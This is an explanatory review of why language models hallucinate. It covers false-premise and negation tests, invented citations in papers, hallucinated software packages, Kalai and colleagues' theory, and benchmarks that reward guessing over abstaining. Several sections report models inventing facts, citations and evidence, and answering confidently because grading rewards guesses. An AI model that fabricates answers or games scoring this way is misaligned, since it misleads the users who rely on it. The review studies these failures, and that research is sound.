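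A model may also answer about something else without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", it might describe the "death-inducing signaling complex", which is real. Jung and Gonen looked for hallucinated replies that replaced the made-up concept with a nearly identical phrase found in Dolma. Reclassifying all of these as abstentions would lower the hallucination rate by only 0.45 points on average. They could not reliably count switches to less similar terms, so the total may be higher. A user who misses such a switch will still believe that the made-up term is real.

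### Completing a false sentence about Saturn

In research from the time of Llama 2, the false presupposition often contained a "not". Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, asked three open models with 13 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". Saturn is the second largest, so a good reply would point out the error, but a typical bad reply ranked it sixth.

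They also asked the models for a true sentence based on keywords such as "Barack Obama, US Presidential Election, not, 2008". A correct answer could be that Obama, not John McCain, won the 2008 election, but the models tended to write that Obama did not win. In another task, the models had to give five facts about a famous person, with or without a "not" in each. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, counting partly wrong sentence completions as wrong.

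| Model | False sentence | Keywords | Facts without "not" | Facts with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53.3 | 72 | 25.8 | 59.2 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 78.0 | 73 | 26.2 | 72.0 |
| Orca 2 | 60.0 | 73 | 42.0 | 60.0 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that models have trouble with negation. True negative facts are easy to find (Einstein was not a professional footballer), yet the models got most of them wrong. The sentences about Saturn are harder to interpret. When Varshney and colleagues removed the "not", Llama 2 completed nearly every sentence correctly. But removing it also made the sentences true, so the problem could have been the false premise rather than the negation. A false sentence without "not", such as "Saturn is the smallest planet because", would have helped to separate the two explanations.

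In the fourth task, a model had to select all the correct options from a list, such as every country that had never hosted the Winter Olympics. Its score was the share of options it handled correctly, by selecting a right one or leaving out a wrong one. Selecting everything would have scored 51.4%. Vicuna barely beat this with 54.0%, while Llama 2 scored 62.2% and Orca 2 74.0%.

Varshney and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucinations in Llama 2's completions. Warning the model that a prompt might be misleading helped, and adding worked examples helped more. Asking it to correct its own answer also helped. But all these methods caused new errors on true sentences. When the model corrected itself, most of the new errors came from inserting "not" into a correct answer.

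### False premises in newer models

*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle the simple false-premise questions that earlier models struggled with, and argues for subtler tests. Newer models' performance depends a good deal on how the user phrases the false claim.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into prompts with five levels of presupposition. The weakest prompt was a neutral question, and the strongest demanded an article citing evidence for the claim. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model rejected and of true claims it accepted, with little or no reasoning and with more reasoning.

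| Model | False claims rejected, little reasoning | False claims rejected, more reasoning | True claims accepted, little reasoning | True claims accepted, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
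| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

With more reasoning, every model rejected more of the false claims, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of them. Qwen 3 8B also accepted fewer true claims, so part of its improvement may come from a greater tendency to disagree.

With the strongest prompts, the models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. These prompts ask for persuasive writing, so a model that complies may be following the instruction rather than accepting the claim, but the result is still poor for someone who wants the truth. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures by two of the models and found invented evidence in about 12%, nearly all in response to the two strongest kinds of prompt.

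*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices, and included questions about the properties of things that do not exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. Three small models from other families did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

Differences between larger models can be just as wide. BullshitBench v2, published by the model-ranking site Arena, has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have helped it slightly. Reasoning made the results worse for several model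 families, unlike in Sathyanathan and colleagues' results. The tasks differ, since a model can reason its way from a false claim to the true alternative, but a nonsensical question has no answer.

### Does web search fix these errors?

Most of the models in these tests had to rely on what they learned in training. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstained when asked about the study's made-up concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They give no rates, but the effect makes sense because the web covers far more real things than a model can recall. A failed search is therefore much stronger evidence that something doesn't exist than an unfamiliar name is.

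Search helps less with rare things that few web pages mention, and perhaps with languages other than English. Some hospitals and government agencies also can't let a model send their questions to a search engine. If a question attaches a false detail to something real, the search will find many pages about the real thing, which may make the question seem sound.

Varshney and colleagues saw an early sign of this with the sentences about Saturn. Llama 2 hallucinated more when they gave it web results for each false sentence, although web results helped it complete true ones. They suggest that the extra material pushed the model to answer a prompt it should have rejected.

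Newer assistants with built-in search are much better at using what they find, but false details still mislead them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions based on BBC News reports published the same day. Four leading assistants answered 88% to 96% correctly. When each question was changed to include a false detail, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

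Noticing the false detail and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article on the same study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its search often found the correct facts anyway. GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy, at 19%. The ranking is unlikely to hold for current assistants, because all four models date from 2025 and the altered questions came from only four days of news in English. But the fall in accuracy shows that a model with access to the right pages may still fail to correct the question.

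### Citations to papers that nobody wrote

In all of these tests, the falsehood came from the user. A model can also invent something itself, as when someone asks for references on a topic and it lists a paper that doesn't exist. The request assumes only that relevant papers exist, which is usually true. It contains no made-up name, so a signal that responds to unfamiliar names in the question can't prevent the error.

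*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the results in three scholarly databases. Of the 69,557 citations, 40,529 had a confirmed match. The share without one ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates probably overstate the share of invented citations a little, because a web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented citations were real. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work, which more training documents would have mentioned.

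When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts induce the fabrication and that it isn't intrinsic to the models. But the result shows only that these models rarely give citations without being asked. The replies may still have contained other kinds of false claims, and the software that searched them used strict criteria that could miss an informal mention of a paper.

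Invented citations tended to differ from one reply to the next. A citation was real 95.6% of the time if at least three models gave it, and 88.9% of the time if one model repeated it in separate replies to the same prompt. Users can filter out many invented citations by asking more than once, although looking up the paper is more reliable.

Researchers do not always check that the references a language model gives them exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections. They first searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed items that weren't academic works, corrected badly extracted titles and looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

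Some references went unmatched even in papers written before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues used the rate of unmatched references in those papers as a baseline and counted only the increase above it as hallucination. For example, if 1.0% of references had always gone unmatched and the figure rose to 1.4%, they would attribute the additional 0.4 percentage points to language models. The method estimates a total without deciding whether any particular reference is fake. The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

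| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Most of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a 10% sample of papers.

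These percentages are much smaller than Naser's, but they have a different denominator. Naser counted only references that models supplied, while Zhao and colleagues counted all references in finished papers, and people presumably found most of those references themselves. If 20% of the references that models supply were invented and authors checked none of them, a rate of 0.39% would mean that about 2% of all references on arXiv came from models.

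Part of the increase could have causes other than language models, such as more citations to sources that databases don't cover. But unmatched references were fairly stable until late 2022, and they later rose more in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields). The estimate may also be too low, because it misses invented references that happen to use a real title, and Google Scholar could make an invented paper look real if several authors had cited it.

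Most of the increase in fake references on arXiv came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, so the cause is more likely to be many authors accepting some suggestions without checking them than a few wholly fabricated papers. Moderators rejected a disproportionate share of the affected arXiv submissions, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references got past them. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

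Software developers face a similar problem when a model tells them to install a package that doesn't exist, because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) retested this with five newer models, which refused between 1.3% and 31.5% of the requests. A count of invented packages would therefore partly reflect how often each model agreed to help.

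Publishing an invented name also makes it harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has entries for a growing number of papers that don't exist, because other papers cite them. A search for one of these titles now returns a result, so an assistant that relies on search no longer gets the empty result that would have suggested the paper doesn't exist.

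## Why does a model assert instead of saying "no" or "I don't know"?

Models invent papers and biographies even though they can write "I don't know". Many can also doubt or deny that a thing exists, as GPT-OSS 20B usually did in *PhantomBench* when a question raised the possibility that it didn't exist. Models first pick up the habit of answering from the text they learn from, and developers can strengthen or weaken it in later training.

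### What people leave unwritten

Most true negative statements never appear in print. A biography gives its subject's birthday but doesn't list the 364 days on which the subject wasn't born. People tend to write a denial only when someone might believe the opposite, so many writers have denied that the planet Vulcan exists, but none have denied the existence of a composer whose name a user has just made up.

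Under the closed-world assumption, anything a source doesn't list is false. If an airline's timetable shows no Tuesday flight to Oslo, there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, anything unlisted is merely unknown. If an encyclopedia article doesn't mention a botanist's children, the botanist may still have had some. Most training text is open-world, but a few parts, such as the periodic table and the official list of emoji, are complete. Writers seldom say which assumption applies, so a model has to learn what an absence means separately for each subject.

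The shortage of written denials matters less when a question has only one right answer. A person has only one birthday, so a sentence that gives it rules out every other date. "Wellington is the capital of New Zealand" rules out Canberra in the same way. But sentences about real composers, however many there are, don't rule out the existence of another composer.

Chen and colleagues studied this shortage of written denials in *Say What You Mean!* (2023), using negative commonsense facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. Models of the time often failed to write a true sentence from keywords for such a fact, yet they could correctly answer the matching yes/no question. Chen and colleagues attributed the mismatch partly to how rarely people write negative facts down. The later keyword test by Varshney and colleagues is consistent with this. Both tests used models that are now old.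 The correct yes/no answers suggest that the shortage affected what the models wrote more than what they had learned.

Researchers who build databases of facts have tried to add the missing negative statements. *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?* (2023) cites work on adding "interesting" ones, and a project that mined an "anti-knowledge base" from updates to Wikipedia. Choosing which statements to add is the hard part, because true negative statements are endless and most are useless, such as "Einstein was not a bridge".

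Some theories of hallucination adopt the closed-world assumption themselves. In Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could produce. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

### Writing a true sentence and recognizing one

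In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that base models will make errors even if their training text contains none. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. A judge sees a valid statement from the training distribution half the time and a randomly chosen error the other half. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

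error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

The bound follows from adding up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 30% of the valid text. Its overall error rate is 20%, which doubles to 40%. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so those errors must make up more than 10% of the model's output. Because the judge rejects 30% of the valid text, rejected statements must also make up about 30% of a calibrated model's output. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest are errors. The model's error rate in writing is therefore at least 40%, minus the two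 corrections.

The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has learned some people's names but nothing about their birthdays, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every statement then falls just below the cutoff, and the judge rejects them all. The judge is wrong only about the valid statements, which gives it an error rate of one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

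The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid statements. For true/false questions the two are equally common, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right side can't rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. For the bound to be useful, δ must also be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's fit to its training text.

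The theorem applies only to models that are well calibrated as models of human text, so it doesn't prove that every language model must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. The theorem may not apply to assistants either, because their later training has other goals. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

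The argument also doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. Poor representation is only one reason a model might judge badly. Kalai and colleagues describe an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A model that couldn't encode "not" would make errors for a similar reason. But the model that guesses birthdays has no such defect and makes errors because it lacks the facts. A false assertion is therefore little evidence that a model can't represent falsity.

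### Facts that appear only once

The same theory gives a rough estimate of how often a base model will make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays, with six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two botanists. Two of the ten are about someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%.

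Alan Turing showed that this number also estimates the chance that the next example will be about someone new. The people who wrote the training text knew the birthdays they were writing about, so a calibrated model that imitates them gives a date even for a person it hasn't seen before. It will therefore guess on about 20% of birthday examples, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong.

For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

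error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20%, each question has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. So "20% singletons means 20% hallucinations" is a good approximation only for a very large training set. The paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be raised by much.

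Real facts are often less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A composer's name may suggest a nationality, so a guess about the composer's birthplace can do better than chance. The theorem fits questions about made-up names even less well, because it assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and few training examples ask about a person who never lived. Kalai and colleagues list unusual questions as a separate cause of error, and the singleton rate does not estimate the error rate on them.

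### How grading rewards a guess

Later training can teach a model to decline, as the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure will rank higher than one that abstains.

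"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

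p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) For a model that is 50% confident, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. The table shows the expected score from answering at other levels of confidence.

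| Confidence | t = 0 (ordinary grading) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a model that often abstains and one that rarely does could each be best under a different unstated penalty. They also want test writers to add these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, since one more specialist hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing.

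### Is grading really the cause?

Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks but did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers also train models on human preferences, and people may like confident answers for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. The argument about incentives is sound, but the survey doesn't show how much of the problem those incentives explain.

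*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and that training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Developers commonly train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, which is another form of right-or-wrong grading, so the decline offers some indirect support for the incentive account.

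*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the failure occurs when the model turns that information into a reply. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer made it reject more false claims. This doesn't contradict the *AbstentionBench* result, which concerns what a model learns when developers train it to reason, not how much a finished model reasons about a question.

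Web search gives a model fewer occasions to guess, but it doesn't seem to make the argument obsolete. In reply to this objection, Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues suits questions about unfamiliar things better than questions about things that don't exist. If a model is asked about a real hamlet missing from its training text, 0 points is a fair score for "I don't know". If it is asked how long a year lasts on Vulcan, the best reply is that there is no such planet. That reply deserves a full point, but receives it only if the answer key allows for denials. A model trained entirely on questions with ordinary answers could become very good at abstaining and still never learn when to reply "no". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are an incomplete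 set of categories.

### Why a guess sounds certain

A model that is unsure of a date spreads its probability over many possible sentences, each of which sounds certain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, instructing it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The differences between the replies reveal the model's uncertainty, but a user who asks only once sees a single date with no sign of doubt.

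Training text encourages models to assert, because people who write about a birthday usually know it. Grading does too, because "some time in autumn" may be the most accurate answer a model can give, but a grader who expects a date will mark it wrong, while "30 September" has some chance of being right. Models also have no natural way to put very low confidence into a sentence. Kalai and colleagues note how odd it would sound for a model to say it was 1/365 certain of a date.

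In other cases the model has little uncertainty to express. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) combined tests of what a model knows with measures of its uncertainty, and found that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. These errors were consistent across models and datasets, and distinguishable from other hallucinations. They were also difficult for existing methods of reducing hallucination, many of which look for signs of uncertainty.

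Such errors differ from those of a student who bluffs when unsure, and a stated confidence threshold can do less to prevent them. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right. With t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. The model will answer because its confidence is above the threshold, and it will lose an average of 3 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3). Training on that score might correct the overconfidence, because the penalty is severe, but only on the kinds of question where the model was overconfident during training. A user's question may be of a different kind.

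### What does a 4.2% hallucination rate mean?

The most prominent test to penalize wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and the models answer without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

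incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it is wrong on only 10% of the questions.

In November 2026, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that this Google model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time". The number matches Artificial Analysis' own page, which gives a rounded 4% for the model's medium reasoning setting, the lowest rate of any model listed. But "of the time" is wrong. The 4.2% is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Voss puts Gemini 4 Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so it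 fails on at most 55%, and its wrong answers make up at most 0.042 × 55% = 2.3% of all questions. (Voss also reports that a Grok model hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions, which appears to be the same mistake.)

Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest net score, behaves very differently. At its maximum reasoning setting, it scores 67 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many correct answers as incorrect ones and refusals are not penalized. It also has the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as this description implies, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, would then be about 12/21, or 57%.

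The same model could produce either pattern. Suppose a well-calibrated model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident about 40 of them, 60% confident about another 40, and 10% confident about the last 20. The table shows what happens if it answers only above a given confidence level.

| Answers when confidence is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
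| 0% | 64 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 28 |
| 50% | 62 | 18 | 20 | 47% | 44 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% | 36 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in each row. The middle row has the best net score because a wrong answer loses one point, and 50% is the right threshold for that penalty. The last row has by far the lowest hallucination rate. Which measure is better depends on the purpose, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

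A low hallucination rate is also easy to achieve on its own, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%, behind two of Google's most capable models.

### How much have models improved?

When the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark launched (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), only three frontier models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, compared with about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

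Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) attributed part of a later model's rise in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking to fewer hallucinations.

That ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives some idea of what happens when a mainstream score penalizes wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues asked. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 8% and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 4%. The company's current methodology lists 10% and 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and almost none wrong, the current weights make a guess worthwhile only above 50% confidence. One more correct answer among 3,000 questions adds 10/3,000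 of a point. One more wrong answer subtracts the same amount, 5/1,500 of a point, because it raises the hallucination rate, which has only 1,500 answers in its denominator, by 1/1,500.

Developers now lose ranking points for confident guesses, and hallucination rates have fallen. This is consistent with the incentive account but doesn't prove it, because Google has not shown that the index influenced its training. The penalty also covers only a small part of the index. HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, has a weight of 10% and counts only correct answers.

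A penalty can also fail to change the incentive. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, gives a task no credit if the document contains a serious hallucination. But its main score also gives no credit if the document misses a single requirement. A model that lacks a required fact will score zero if it leaves the fact out, so inventing one can't lower that score and may raise it if the judges don't notice.

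### What abstention costs

In the invented example, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removes 16 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. A user who can check the answers may prefer to have all 40. Right answers are also lost in practice, since Llama 3.1 8B declined most of Bang and colleagues' ordinary Wikipedia questions.

A better-calibrated model can decline more of the questions it would get wrong and fewer of those it would get right. A search tool can help answer the questions it declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, suit systems that send declined questions to an outside source.

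Teaching a model more facts is a less reliable way to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which further training on new information lowered hallucination at first and later raised it. They also say that training on human preferences reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Repeating a misconception is a different problem from inventing a birthday, because the model learned the misconception from its training text.

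A model that abstains perfectly on AA-Omniscience may still describe things that don't exist. The benchmark tests recall of facts, so a model should decline when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't test whether a model rejects questions about things that never existed. The method Yoon and colleagues used to train models on "not" doesn't cover this either, because all their questions have an acceptable answer. A developer who wants a model to say both "I don't know" and "that doesn't exist" has to train and grade for both, with made-up names and obscure real ones in the same test.
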